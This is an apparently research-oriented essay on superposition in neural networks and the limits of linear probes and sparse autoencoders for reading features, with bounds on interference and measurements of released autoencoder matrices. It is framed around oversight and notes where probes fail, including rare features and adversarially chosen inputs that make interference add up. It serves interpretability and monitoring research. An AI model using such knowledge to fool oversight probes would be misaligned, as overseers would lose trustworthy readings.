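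These examples are tiny, but *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studies the same kind of network with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at once. Narrow networks dropped some features completely, even though all features were equally common and important. Wider networks represented more features, and above a critical width they represented all of them. Networks of every width tested represented more features than they had dimensions.

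The critical width comes from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature adds an error proportional to k/F, however wide the layer is. Keeping it adds interference proportional to

(k² / (dF)) log(F/k),

which shrinks as the layer gets wider. The two costs are similar when d is roughly k log(F/k), multiplied by a constant. For 50 active features out of 10,000, k log(F/k) is about 265. Doubling the number of active features raises this to 460, while having ten times as many features in total raises it only to 380. What matters most is how many features are active at once.

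When some features were more common than others, the networks represented the rarest ones last. Common features received more of the available dimensions and had less interference. This is a problem for oversight because many of the things people most want to detect are rare, and no probe can recover a feature from a layer if training has dropped it.

Guo and colleagues cite results from language models that fit both regimes, including errors that fall roughly in inverse proportion to width. But their theory covers networks that reconstruct independent or uniformly correlated features, whereas language models predict text whose features are related in complicated ways. Shi and colleagues note that features that rarely occur together can share a dimension without causing much error, while those that often occur together may be separated or point in similar directions. They also describe a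 model with a different objective, in which features share dimensions only if their distribution has heavier tails than a bell curve. A feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability when active meets this condition if it is active on less than a third of inputs.

### Why noise during training makes activations sparse

Sparse features don't require sparse activations. In the toy networks, a single active feature can change every number in the compressed layer. Units stay mostly inactive only if something else in training keeps them off, and Bricken and colleagues found that noise does this.

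They added random noise to images, or to another network's activations for those images, and trained networks to reconstruct the clean version. A ReLU unit passes on almost all of the noise in its input when that input is far above zero and almost none when it is far below. The next table shows the mean squared error the noise causes in the unit's output, relative to the variance of the input noise.

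| Clean input to the unit, in standard deviations of the noise | Error passed on |
|---|---|
| 2 above zero | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 below zero | 0.08 |
| 2 below zero | 0.006 |

Training therefore favours units that stay well below zero most of the time and, when they respond, rise far enough above zero that noise can't switch them off. Noise also does more damage when it affects several units in the same way, so training pushes units to specialise in different patterns. In the trained networks, the units' offsets became negative and settled near a common value. Replacing them with a single shared offset made almost no difference to performance or sparsity. Bricken and colleagues compare this shared offset to the role of inhibitory neurons, which APL fills in the fly.

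This seems to conflict with the finding that sparse random codes amplify noise, but here training sets the connections. In the earlier theory, too, sparse codes suppressed noise once learning had shaped the input connections to reflect which patterns belonged together. But noise doesn't always favour sparseness. In sparse distributed memory and attention, which look up stored patterns by similarity, a noisier query requires averaging over more neurons or patterns.

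The team also added noise before the MLP layers of their small GPT-2 models. At one fairly high noise level, the share of active units fell from 17% to 6% in the first layer, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. Activity stayed sparse after the team removed the noise, and the models' performance did not change significantly. AlexNet, an image network, did much worse. Its accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62%, and its apparent sparseness came from units that never fired.

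Ordinary training does not usually add noise like this, and the baseline networks were less sparse than those trained with noise. A standard language model is therefore not guaranteed to have a code as sparse as the fly's, although training still strongly favors crowding features together when they are sparse.

### Five predictions

The fly and the toy networks suggest five predictions about reading features in trained networks. Published results give each prediction some support in flies or model circuits, but applying any of them to trained networks is an inference.

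1. A sparse expansion should make arbitrary questions easier for a linear reader. If features simply add up in a layer, no linear probe can report whether exactly one of two features is active, as in the sugar example. An expansion with thresholds should help most with questions like this. It should help much less with a feature that already has a clean direction of its own. This is the smallest step from the fly, because researchers can add a random expansion to any layer.

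2. Excessive sparseness should make readings noisy. Suppose a probe adds up the active units in a layer of 3,072, and rewording a text switches each of them off with a probability of one half. With 17% of units active, the total varies by about 4% of its average. With 2% active it varies by 13%, and with only three units active it varies by 58%, and all three switch off one time in eight. Theory and simulations support this prediction for random layers. A trained layer may keep its active units much more stable, in which case the harm would begin only at extreme sparseness.

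3. A code shaped by a task should favour what the task uses and can make other properties harder to read. *Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?* (2021) cites work in which learned input connections preserved similarities between inputs better than random ones. But training in model circuits also lowered the dimension for new, arbitrary patterns, and the toy networks dropped features that counted for little. Predicting text is a very broad task, so a language model has some reason to represent almost anything that affects what comes next. The penalty should be larger for properties that matter to an overseer but barely affect the text, and after further training on a narrow task.

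4. Features that few units carry should be harder to learn to read. Flies learn poorly about smells that activate few Kenyon cells, and a simple probe has a similar problem. Suppose a layer has 768 units with independent noise, and a researcher has 1,000 labelled examples, half of them with the feature. The probe's weights are the difference between the average activations with and without it. If the feature shifts 64 units by a quarter of a standard deviation each, the probe separates the two groups by 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 2 for a perfect probe. If it shifts only four units by that amount, the separation is 0.14 instead of a possible 0.5. Getting as close to the ideal as in the first case would take 16,000 examples.

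This is the least secure of the five. A single unit that shifts by two standard deviations would be as easy to read as the 64 weaker ones combined. In the residual stream, the number of units carrying a feature depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, so the useful measure there is the feature's total effect compared with other variation. Rare features may be harder to read both because training gives them less room and because researchers have fewer examples of them.

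5. A reader should need fitting to each individual network. Take the French probe from the introduction, with weights 1 and −0.5, and rotate the layer by a quarter turn. The French sentence's activations change from (2.0, 0.5) to (−0.5, 2.0), and the probe's output falls from 1.75 to −1.5, well below its threshold of 0.5. The correct weights are now 0.5 and 1. Two training runs can differ in this way and still do the same job, just as two flies use different Kenyon cells for the same smell. In an MLP layer the thresholds rule out most rotations, but the units can still appear in any order.

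The reader may not have to start from nothing, though. *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic* (2026) reports that the relationships among smells in the mushroom body's code are very similar across flies, despite the random wiring. If the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs were the same in two networks, their codes would differ only by a rotation or reflection. A researcher could work out that transformation from unlabelled text and use it to adapt the old probe to the new network. Real networks will match less exactly. Bricken found that features from sparse autoencoders recurred across two training runs of a small transformer much more consistently than individual neurons did. A copy of a network with only a little further training should be easier to match, since it starts with the same directions.

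## How many features can a linear probe read from a crowded layer?

The toy networks in the previous section stored more features than they had dimensions whenever the features were sparse enough. How much this reduces a linear probe's accuracy depends mostly on how many features are active at once, and much less on how many the layer stores. It also depends on whether the probe must work on every input or only on typical ones, because a layer that is easy to read on typical inputs can be impossible to read on others.

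### How much interference is unavoidable

Suppose we scale every probe so that it outputs exactly 1 when its own feature is active alone at strength 1. The output of probe i is then the wanted feature plus interference:

vᵢ·h = xᵢ + the sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ over all other features j,

where Mᵢⱼ = vᵢ·wⱼ is what probe i outputs when only feature j is active.

These numbers form a table M with one row per probe and one column per feature. A perfect table would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. No such table exists when F is larger than d, because a layer with d dimensions allows at most d independent rows.

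The size of the unavoidable interference is easiest to work out when each probe uses its feature's own direction as its weights. The table is then symmetric and has at most d eigenvalues above zero. Those eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is F, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries. If d numbers have a fixed total, their squares have the smallest sum when the numbers are all equal, here F/d each. The squared entries therefore add up to at least d(F/d)² = F²/d. The diagonal accounts for F of this, which leaves at least F(F − d)/d for the F(F − 1) entries off the diagonal. The average squared interference between two features is therefore at least

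(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove the same bound for probes whose weights differ from the feature directions, so no choice of weights can get below it. For the fan of three features in two dimensions, the bound is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25, the square of the fan's overlaps of 0.5.

The measured interference depends on how the probes are scaled. Borobia and colleagues take the same fan and shrink one probe's weights to a tenth of their size and the other two probes' weights to a twentieth. The largest interference falls from 0.5 to 0.05, apparently far below the limit, but the probes also barely respond to their own features. Scaling the weights back up returns the largest interference to 0.5.

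When the number of features F is much larger than the layer's width d, the lower bound on interference is close to 1/d and hardly changes as the layer stores more features. In a layer of width 4,096, the bound is only 7% higher for 10 million features than for 65,536. Random directions come very close to the bound, while the sparse autoencoder directions that Borobia and colleagues measured have somewhat more interference.

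### A layer with 16 features per dimension

For a layer with d = 4,096 and F = 65,536, the bound is 0.00023, so the typical overlap between two features is its square root, about 0.015. Suppose each feature is either off or on at strength 1, and a probe reports its feature as active when the output exceeds 0.5.

Each active feature then shifts the readings of all the other probes up or down by about 0.015. If the directions are effectively random, the shifts partly cancel, and the total interference from k active features roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.015√k. The table shows the effect across all 65,536 probes.

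| Active features | Standard deviation of the interference | False alarms per input | Missed features per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.006 | Almost none |
| 100 | 0.15 | 31 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 3,200 | 20 |

With 40 active features, the threshold is more than five standard deviations from zero, and false alarms occur on fewer than one input in 150. With 100 active features, the threshold is 3.3 standard deviations from zero, and with 400 it is only 1.7. Increasing the number of active features from 40 to 400 therefore produces about 500,000 times as many false alarms. Errors depend on the size of the signal relative to the spread of the interference, as in the fly's error formula.

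Almost all features are inactive on any one input, so false alarms outnumber misses and a higher threshold helps. With 100 active features, a threshold of 0.63 gives about one false alarm and 0.7 misses per input. With 400, no threshold works well. Even at a threshold of 1, where the probes miss half the active features, about 31 false alarms remain.

Monitoring only one feature produces fewer false alarms, but the interference on that feature's probe is just as large, because it comes from everything active in the layer. With 100 active features and a threshold of 0.5, a single probe gives a false alarm on about one input in 2,100. If the feature is present on only one input in a million, the probe gives about 475 false alarms for every real case.

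The bell curve is an approximation. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, tested it in simulations with up to 4,096 random directions, 512 dimensions and 24 active features. With 40,000 trials per setting, the approximation closely matched the measured failure rate when failures were rare. The simulated layers were smaller than the one in the example, and their features were unrelated. In a trained network, features that often occur together might all push a probe the same way, so that their effects add up instead of cancelling.

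### What it takes to read every input

If 34 active features each raised the same probe's output by 0.015, the output would pass 0.5 even though the probe's own feature was absent. With random directions, about nine active features can be enough, because the largest overlaps are about four times the typical size.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how wide a layer must be to rule this out for every combination of up to k active features. They allow each feature any strength between −1 and 1, and require every probe's output to be within a fixed error ε of the true strength. For a given ε, they proved that a width proportional to k² log F is enough, and that the width must be at least proportional to

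(k² / log k) log(F/k).

A nonlinear decoder needs a width proportional to only k log(F/k). When the number of active features doubles, a linear decoder needs nearly four times the width, while a nonlinear decoder needs at most about twice the width. In both cases, the number of stored features can grow exponentially with the width.

The proof that k² log F is enough uses random directions. Each of the d entries of a direction is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen at random, and each probe uses its feature's own direction. The chance that two such directions overlap by more than ε/k is at most

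2 exp(−d(ε/k)²/2).

If d is at least 4(k/ε)² log F, with natural logarithms, this chance is so small that some set of F directions must have no such pair. Each active feature then shifts a probe by at most ε/k, so k of them shift it by at most ε. With 65,536 features and an error of 0.5, the formula gives a width of about 4,400 for five active features and 17,700 for ten. At a width of 4,096, it guarantees this error for at most four active features.

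The lower limit is harder to prove because a probe's weights don't have to point in its feature's direction. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6, but probes with weights (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) read both features perfectly. The proof therefore has to show that some probe responds too strongly to features other than its own, not just that some directions overlap, so it uses the table M.

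The argument starts from a theorem by Noga Alon. If a table has 1s on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere, it must have many independent rows, and M has at most d independent rows. (The diagonal entries of M may differ from 1 by up to ε, but rescaling fixes this.) If d is too small, any group of F/(4k + 1) features must include two that interfere by more than ε/k. For 65,536 features with 40 active, such a group has about 407 features.

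We can draw a dot for each feature and a line between any two that interfere this strongly. Every group of 407 dots contains at least one line. By Turán's theorem, a classic result in graph theory, there must then be so many lines that at least one probe receives strong interference from 2k different features. At least k of those push the probe in the same direction. Turning on only these k features makes the output wrong by more than k × ε/k = ε, which breaks the requirement.

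### Why a threshold doesn't remove the gap

Garg and colleagues found that the lower limit still applies when features are simply on or off and each probe has its own threshold, even though a probe that only has to detect whether a feature is on can tolerate large errors in the feature's strength.

A threshold works only if every input with the feature gives a higher output than every input without it. When the feature is active alone, its probe outputs 1, so the threshold must be below 1. By the same argument about dots and lines, a layer that is too narrow has k other features that each shift the probe's output by more than 1/k. If they all raise the output, then an input with those k features but not the probed one gives an output above 1. That is higher than the output when the probed feature is active alone, so no threshold can sort the two inputs correctly.

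Adding an offset and a ReLU, or any other function that never decreases, doesn't help either, because such a function can stretch or flatten the differences between outputs but can't reverse their order.

### How a nonlinear decoder does better

A linear probe treats interference as noise, but a nonlinear decoder can identify which features caused it. The standard method picks the list of feature strengths with the smallest total strength among those that would produce exactly the observed activations.

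In the fan example, the first two features at full strength give the activations (0.5, 0.87), and the simple probes output half the true strengths. If strengths can't be negative, the only lists that fit these activations are (1, 1, 0) and lists that add the same amount to all three features, such as (1.2, 1.2, 0.2). Choosing the list with the smallest total gives (1, 1, 0), which matches the true strengths. The same method recovers the second feature in the introduction's example of a missed feature, where interference brought the probe's output to zero.

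Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, cite a result that this method recovers a typical set of k active features from about 2k log(F/k) dimensions if the activations contain no noise and the feature strengths are not negative. For 400 active features out of 65,536, that is about 4,080 dimensions. The layer in the example is just wide enough for the method to recover all 400, even though linear probes on it give 3,200 false alarms per input.

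However, the decoder needs the directions of all the features, including those nobody has thought to look for. A linear probe needs only its own weights, which researchers can fit from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders try to learn all the directions, but Vompa points out that a standard one still reads its latents with a weighted sum followed by a simple cutoff, so it has the same limits as a linear probe.

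Vompa tested sparse autoencoders that work in several steps. They estimate which features are active, subtract from the input what those features would produce, and use the remainder to correct the estimate. On artificial data with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, they identified active features better than single-step autoencoders did.

The results for real networks are mixed. In one test, Vompa replaced a layer's activations in the language model Qwen3-4B with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. It rose by 0.100 with a one-step autoencoder and by 0.041 with one that picked out features one at a time over 32 steps. But with another method, which corrected all the features together, it rose by 0.132 after 16 steps, more than with a single step. These tests measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, not whether it finds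 the right features.

### Why typical inputs are easier than the worst ones

Linear probes can tolerate many more active features if they don't have to work on every possible input. Each active feature shifts a probe's output by about 1/√d. If all k shifts have the same sign, they add up to k/√d, which reaches the threshold of 0.5 when k is about √d/2. If the signs are random, the total is usually around √(k/d), which doesn't reach 0.5 until k is about d/4. To keep all F probes correct at once, the typical interference must be several times smaller than the threshold, which lowers the limit on k to roughly d/log F.

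*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves both halves of this comparison for support recovery, where the task is only to identify the active features. The reader uses each feature's own direction as a probe, subtracts an offset and applies a ReLU.

In the first setting, every feature is active independently with the same probability. If the directions are spread evenly and overlap little, a linear probe almost always succeeds as long as the expected number of active features is well below d/log F. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of many small independent terms is far from its average. In the second setting, the probe must succeed for every set of k active features, and the limit on k falls to about √d even for the best-spread directions.

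One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that every pair overlaps by exactly 1/7. When six particular features are active, a threshold of 6/7 identifies exactly those six. But no threshold works for every set of four. In the worst case, four active features give an inactive one an output of 4/7, and three other active features reduce an active feature's output to 1 − 3/7, also 4/7. A threshold is therefore guaranteed to work for every input only if at most three features are active.

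Vompa looked at a slightly different case, in which the set of active features is fixed before the directions are drawn at random. Without noise, all the probes are accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2F/δ).

This grows in proportion to k instead of k². The next table compares the limits for the layer with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 features.

| Reader and standard | Active features it can handle |
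|---|---|
| Linear, every input, random directions (guaranteed by Garg and colleagues) | 4 |
| Linear, every input, if all overlaps could equal 0.015 | 33 |
| Linear, 95% chance of no error, random directions (guaranteed by Vompa) | 34 |
| Linear, 95% chance of no error, bell-curve estimate | 47 |
| Nonlinear, typical inputs without noise | About 400 |

The guarantees are conservative, so the true limits may be higher. Even with all overlaps equal to 0.015, the theorem by Ivanitskiy and colleagues would guarantee a 95% chance of success for only about 24 active features here, while the bell-curve estimate is 47.

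Ordinary text is probably closer to the typical case than to the worst one, but it isn't random. If training separates features that often occur together, common inputs would be easier to read than the table suggests. Unusual combinations would not benefit. Someone who knew the features' directions could also search for inputs on which the interference adds up, and a guarantee for random inputs would not cover those.

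We also don't know where a real language model would fall in this table, because nobody can directly count its active features. Sparse autoencoders don't provide an independent count, since researchers often choose the number of active latents themselves (Vompa, for example, set it to 32).

### Few errors on average or no errors at all

"Almost always right" can mean that the expected number of errors per input is close to zero, or that most inputs have no errors at all. The first implies the second, but not the reverse. If one input in 1,000 produces a million errors and the rest produce none, the average is 1,000 errors per input even though 99.9% of inputs have no errors.

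In October 2026, Li and colleagues showed that these two standards can require different widths when a reader has to detect combinations, such as whether features i and j are both active. The difference doesn't arise when the reader only has to decide whether each single feature is active. To detect a pair, their reader adds the outputs of the two probes and compares the sum with a threshold. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so a natural threshold is 1.5. The table gives the width needed to answer the question for every feature or every pair, when log F is much larger than log k.

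| Question | Standard | Width with the threshold halfway | Width with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this feature active? | Expected errors near zero | 8k log F | 2k log F |
| Is this feature active? | Almost certainly no errors | 8k log F | 2k log F |
| Are both features active? | Expected errors near zero | 16k log F | 4k log F |
| Are both features active? | Almost certainly no errors | 8k log F | 2k log F |

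Reading pairs with a low average error takes more width because pairs share features, so their errors come in groups. Suppose 20 features are active in the example layer, and interference raises the output for one of them from 1 to 1.3. About 100 inactive features have outputs above 0.2, and each now forms a false pair with that active feature. Such inputs are rare, but each one adds many errors to the average. A reader that only has to avoid errors on most inputs can ignore these rare cases.

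Li and colleagues simulated a case with 1,024 active features out of about a trillion. In that simulation, 96% of inputs had no wrong pairs, yet the expected number of errors was 2.3 per input. In a more extreme case, with more than 10¹⁹² features, all 4,096 simulated inputs were read perfectly, yet the exact average was 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors.

No real network is close to that size, and the difference in width is small at more realistic sizes. With 4,096 dimensions, 65,536 features and a threshold of 1.5, their formulas allow about 18 active features for a low average error and 20 for no errors. Both numbers are rough because the formulas describe very large layers.

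The choice of standard matters more when researchers test a reader. In another simulation, a sample of 4,096 inputs averaged 0.06 errors. This was below the exact average of 0.33 because the sample contained too few of the rare bad inputs. The share of wrong answers can also mislead. At one width, fewer than one answer in 10²¹ was wrong, but there were so many pairs that 85% of inputs had at least one error.

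Pairs are also easier to read if the reader decides separately whether each feature is active and then checks whether both are, instead of adding the probes together first. This needs only the width for single features. Li and colleagues calculate that, when F = k⁴ and each method uses its best threshold, almost certainly making no errors takes a width of 18k log k with separate decisions and 50k log k with added probes. Thresholding the two probes separately would therefore work better for an overseer who wants to know whether a model has represented both that a statement is false and that the user believes it.

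## Are learned codes easier or harder to read than random ones?

The estimates for the layer with 65,536 features assumed that the features' directions are effectively random. Training could make features easier to read by spreading their directions more evenly or by separating features that often occur together. It could also make them harder to read, as in models of the fly's circuit, where learned input connections improved the code for known smells but lowered its dimension for new ones. Trained codes are slightly worse than random ones when judged over all possible combinations of features, but they may well be better on the combinations that actually occur, at least for common features.

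### How uneven leverage adds interference

Borobia and colleagues found that the gap between a code's interference and the lower bound depends entirely on how evenly its features share leverage. A feature's leverage is roughly the share of a dimension that it has to itself. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the features add up to the number of dimensions, d. If every direction wⱼ has length 1 and S is the d × d table made by adding up wⱼwⱼᵀ over all features, the leverage of feature i is

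hᵢ = wᵢᵀS⁻¹wᵢ.

Suppose each feature is active alone in turn, at strength 1. The squared outputs of a probe with weights v then add up to vᵀSv. Among all the probes that output 1 for feature i, the smallest possible total is 1/hᵢ. The feature itself accounts for 1 of this, so the squared interference from all the others adds up to at least

1/hᵢ − 1.

In the fan of three features in two dimensions, each feature has a leverage of 2/3. The interference is 0.5 per probe and 1.5 in total, which is the lowest possible. If "French" instead has the direction (1, 0), "English" has (−1, 0), and "polite" has (0, 1), the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The probe for "polite" then has no interference, but the other two have 1 each, so the total is 2, a third above the minimum. Raising the leverage of "polite" by 1/3 reduced its interference by 0.5, while lowering the leverages of "French" and "English"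 by only 1/6 each increased their interference by 0.5 each.

Interference grows at an increasing rate as leverage falls, so a code reaches the bound only if every feature has the same leverage, d/F. But a code with equal leverage can still be bad. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a code that uses each of d perpendicular directions for two features. This code reaches the bound, but no reader of any kind can tell the two features in a pair apart.

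### How released codes compare with random ones

Borobia and colleagues measured 40 published matrices and compared them with random codes of the same shapes. Of these matrices, 24 hold the directions of a sparse autoencoder's latents. The other 16 come from the MLP layers of LFM2.5-350M, a small language model, and hold the directions that the MLP units add to its residual stream. (The paper's introduction calls all 40 autoencoders, but its abstract and results list 24.)

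| Source of the directions | Number of codes | Squared interference above the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 7 | 0% to 0.05% |
| Autoencoders for SmolLM2-135M with random weights | 10 | 0.4% to 0.7% |
| Autoencoders for the trained SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 1% to 14% |
| Autoencoders for three Qwen models | 11 | 0.6% to 20% |
| Autoencoders for Pythia-160m | 3 | 7% |
| MLP layers of LFM2.5-350M | 16 | 0.8% or more |

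Random directions almost reach the bound because in a wide layer they all have nearly the same leverage. A code can therefore be close to the bound without being learned. Every released matrix was further from the bound than a random code of the same shape.

The two SmolLM2 rows compare autoencoders for the trained model with autoencoders for a copy with random weights. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained both sets with the same method, on the same text and at the same ten layers. Leverage was clearly uneven only in the set for the trained model. If fitting an autoencoder were enough to make leverage uneven, both sets should show it, so this is good evidence that the excess comes from what the model learned.

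The comparison covers only one pair of small models, and latents that never activate complicate it because their directions still count towards leverage. If the autoencoders for the random model had more such latents, and the directions of those latents had stayed close to their random starting points, that alone would make the code look more random.

It is also uncertain how well latents represent a model's own features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders of many sizes on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 latents. That is more stable than earlier work suggested, but the other 30% may depend on the size chosen. Their theory also predicts that small autoencoders find the most common features and miss rare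 ones. Adding the missing directions could lower the leverage of those already found, but not raise it.

The excess depends more on the layer than on the size of the autoencoder. In Pythia-160m, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,536 raised the excess only from 6.7% to 7.3%. In Qwen3-8B, it was 2%, 8% or 20%, depending on the layer.

These comparisons favor the random codes by assuming that they contain every feature. A real untrained network has not computed most of the features worth reading, such as whether a text is sarcastic. The results are about how well training arranges features, and they are not evidence against its ability to create them.

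### What the extra interference costs a reader

The matrix with the 20% excess has 65,536 latents in 4,096 dimensions, the same size as the example layer in the previous section, and 50 latents are active at a time. If the excess affected all probes equally, typical interference would be about 10% larger. With on-or-off features and a threshold of 0.5, the bell-curve estimate would rise from about 0.1 to 0.7 false alarms per input across all probes. Shrinking the layer to about 3,440 dimensions would have the same effect. In reality, the features with the lowest leverage would produce most of the extra errors, while many others would be as easy to read as in a random code.

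Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features must be active before a linear probe is certain to fail on some combination. A feature with low leverage is easy to imitate, because small amounts of many other features add up to its direction. If its leverage is h, and h is at most 1/2, no weighted sum with a threshold can classify every combination correctly once the number of active features reaches

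1 + √((F − 1)h / (1 − h)).

The SmolLM2 autoencoders have 36,864 latents in 576 dimensions, so the average leverage is 1/64. A feature with this leverage is certain to fail on some combination of 26 active features, and a feature with half this leverage is certain to fail on some combination of 19.

In all 40 released matrices, failure became certain for at least one feature with 4 to 40 fewer active features than in a random code of the same shape. The paper's abstract describes the random code as "still safe" at that point, but this calculation can only prove failure, not safety. EleutherAI's SmolLM2 autoencoders normally run with 64 active latents, so even a random code of that shape would fail by this standard. Probes can still work well if the combinations that defeat them are rare, but the calculation doesn't measure how rare they are.

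### Why the training loss matters

Published matrices can't show which part of training made their leverage uneven, so it helps to also study small networks trained under controlled conditions. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks with 50 ReLU units to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs, each active 2% of the time. Networks trained to minimise squared error learned half the features and ignored the rest. When the pair used the fourth power of the error instead, or any other exponent above 2 that they tried, the networks learned all 100 about equally well.

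The exponent sets how much worse one large error is than many small ones. When errors are squared, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1. When they are raised to the fourth power, it adds 100 times as much as the hundred small errors together. The network then reaches a lower loss by sharing units among all the features, which causes a little interference everywhere.

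In these networks, each feature activates a set of five to seven units, and each unit serves 10 to 12 features. The particular sets hardly matter as long as they are spread evenly across the units, and that even spread is most of what training added to a random code. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built simplified networks in which each feature used five units. With purely random sets, the loss was 1.9 times that of the trained network. With sets chosen to overlap little and use all units equally, it was 1.12 times, about the same as when the simplified design used the trained network's own sets.

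Borobia and colleagues trained 400 networks on the same kind of task. The next table covers the networks with twice as many features as units. It gives the number of active features at which every linear probe for the hardest-to-read feature fails on at least one combination. For example, a value of 4.5 means that a probe can read that feature correctly in every combination of four active features, but not in every combination of five.

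| Units | Trained on squared error | Trained on fourth power | Untrained random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

Training on squared error left no useful linear readout for the worst feature, and average interference was 19 to 32 times the lower bound. Training on the fourth power produced better codes than random ones, but the advantage shrank from 1.8 active features at 200 units to 1.6 at 400, and language models are much wider than that. However, networks of all sizes trained for the same number of steps, so the largest may have needed more training.

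Squared error doesn't always have this effect. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also minimised squared error but still used superposition. They had a ReLU on each output, whereas in this task interference goes straight into the outputs. Language models minimise cross-entropy instead, which penalises giving a low probability to the actual next token. The experiments therefore show that the loss can determine whether features are readable, but not whether cross-entropy makes a language model's features easier or harder to read.

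In the 400-unit networks trained on the fourth power, the output weights could identify the full set of active features at least 95% of the time with two more features active than the best probe the researchers could fit. Both were weighted sums of the same units, so the probe could have used the network's own weights, but the fitting procedure didn't find them. A probe that performs poorly is therefore weak evidence that a trained network has no good linear readout. On untrained codes, though, fitted probes did better than the standard readout.

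### When interference helps

Leverage counts every overlap between features as equally harmful, even if the two features never occur together. In the example with "French", "English" and "polite", suppose that no text is both French and English. With a ReLU on each probe, the code with uneven leverage then gives exactly the right readings for all three features on every possible text. The fan halves the readings when a text is both French and polite, so it is harder to read on the inputs that occur, even though it has less interference by the usual measure.

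Related features may also share dimensions because their relationship matters. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from sharing that only saves space. In its example of five features in three dimensions, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The leverages are 2/3 for features in the triangle and 1/2 for those in the pair. This arrangement is 5% above the bound, well within the range of the released matrices, so some of the measured excess could come from meaningful groups like these.

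In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that training can make interference useful. They trained networks to compress and then reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 words appear in a Wikipedia passage. The true features are known, and they are correlated as words in real text are. The networks gave related words similar directions, so "December" in a passage raised the reading for "Christmas". The months formed a circle in calendar order. No month's direction was at right angles to all the others, yet a linear reader recovered 98% of their variance.

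In an extreme case, the network could barely reconstruct the word "Beatles" when it appeared alone, but it explained more than half of the word's variance in real passages, because other words supplied the missing evidence. In 81% of the passages that contained the word, the reconstruction was better than for the word alone.

This kind of reading depends on which other features usually appear with the one being read. Suppose the reading for "Beatles" is 0.2 for the word itself plus 0.2 for each of "Lennon", "McCartney" and "album", and the threshold is 0.7. A passage with all four words gives 0.8 and passes, while one without "Beatles" gives 0.6 and fails. A travel guide that mentions the Beatles once, with none of the other words, gives only 0.2, so the reader misses it. Prieto and colleagues note that the benefit weakens when correlations in new data differ from those in training.

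### What feature directions look like in language models

The codes measured in real models are mostly close to random, with some related features grouped together. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied four families of open language models and found that the squared overlaps between token vectors fall roughly in proportion to 1/width, as they would for random directions.

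*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compares the vectors that dozens of open models use for their input tokens. In one large class of models, most overlaps between these vectors stay close to zero, much as they are before training, but variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" have clearly similar directions. Guha uses the average overlap plus two standard deviations as a rough limit for unrelated tokens, and this is usually 0.09 or less in these models. For random directions, this limit would be 0.07 in 768 dimensions and 0.03 in 4,096, so the vectors in the wider models are noticeably less spread out than random ones.

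In the other class, this limit is above 0.2 and the average overlap is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Overlap this large looks very bad for reading features, though part of it could be harmless. If all the vectors share one component, a probe with weights orthogonal to that component is unaffected by it, much as inhibition in the fly removes the drive that all Kenyon cells share. Tokens are also only a stand-in for features, which models compute in later layers.

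Autoencoder latents show similar grouping. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) looked at latents that respond to informal language in several languages. In one layer, the average overlap within this group was 0.15, almost eight times the typical size of its overlap with random latents. This overlap may help a reader detect informal language in general, because the latents partly add up, but it makes different kinds of informality harder to tell apart.

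Correlations between inputs can also make a code more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between class directions in small classifiers from separate training runs. When the inputs were correlated across all classes, the correlation between two runs' angles averaged 0.80 to 0.92, depending on the network's size. When the inputs were uncorrelated, it was about 0.17. If this holds in larger models, the angles between their features will be similar from one training run to the next, and adapting an old probe to a new model should be easier than if the codes were random.

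### Which features gain and which lose

Common features seem to get most of the benefit. In one 800-dimensional network that Prieto and colleagues trained, a linear reader could explain at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear reader to reach that threshold, and the remaining 5,400 or so presumably didn't reach it with either. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, more frequent features also tended to have longer vectors, which makes their signal stronger relative to the interference.

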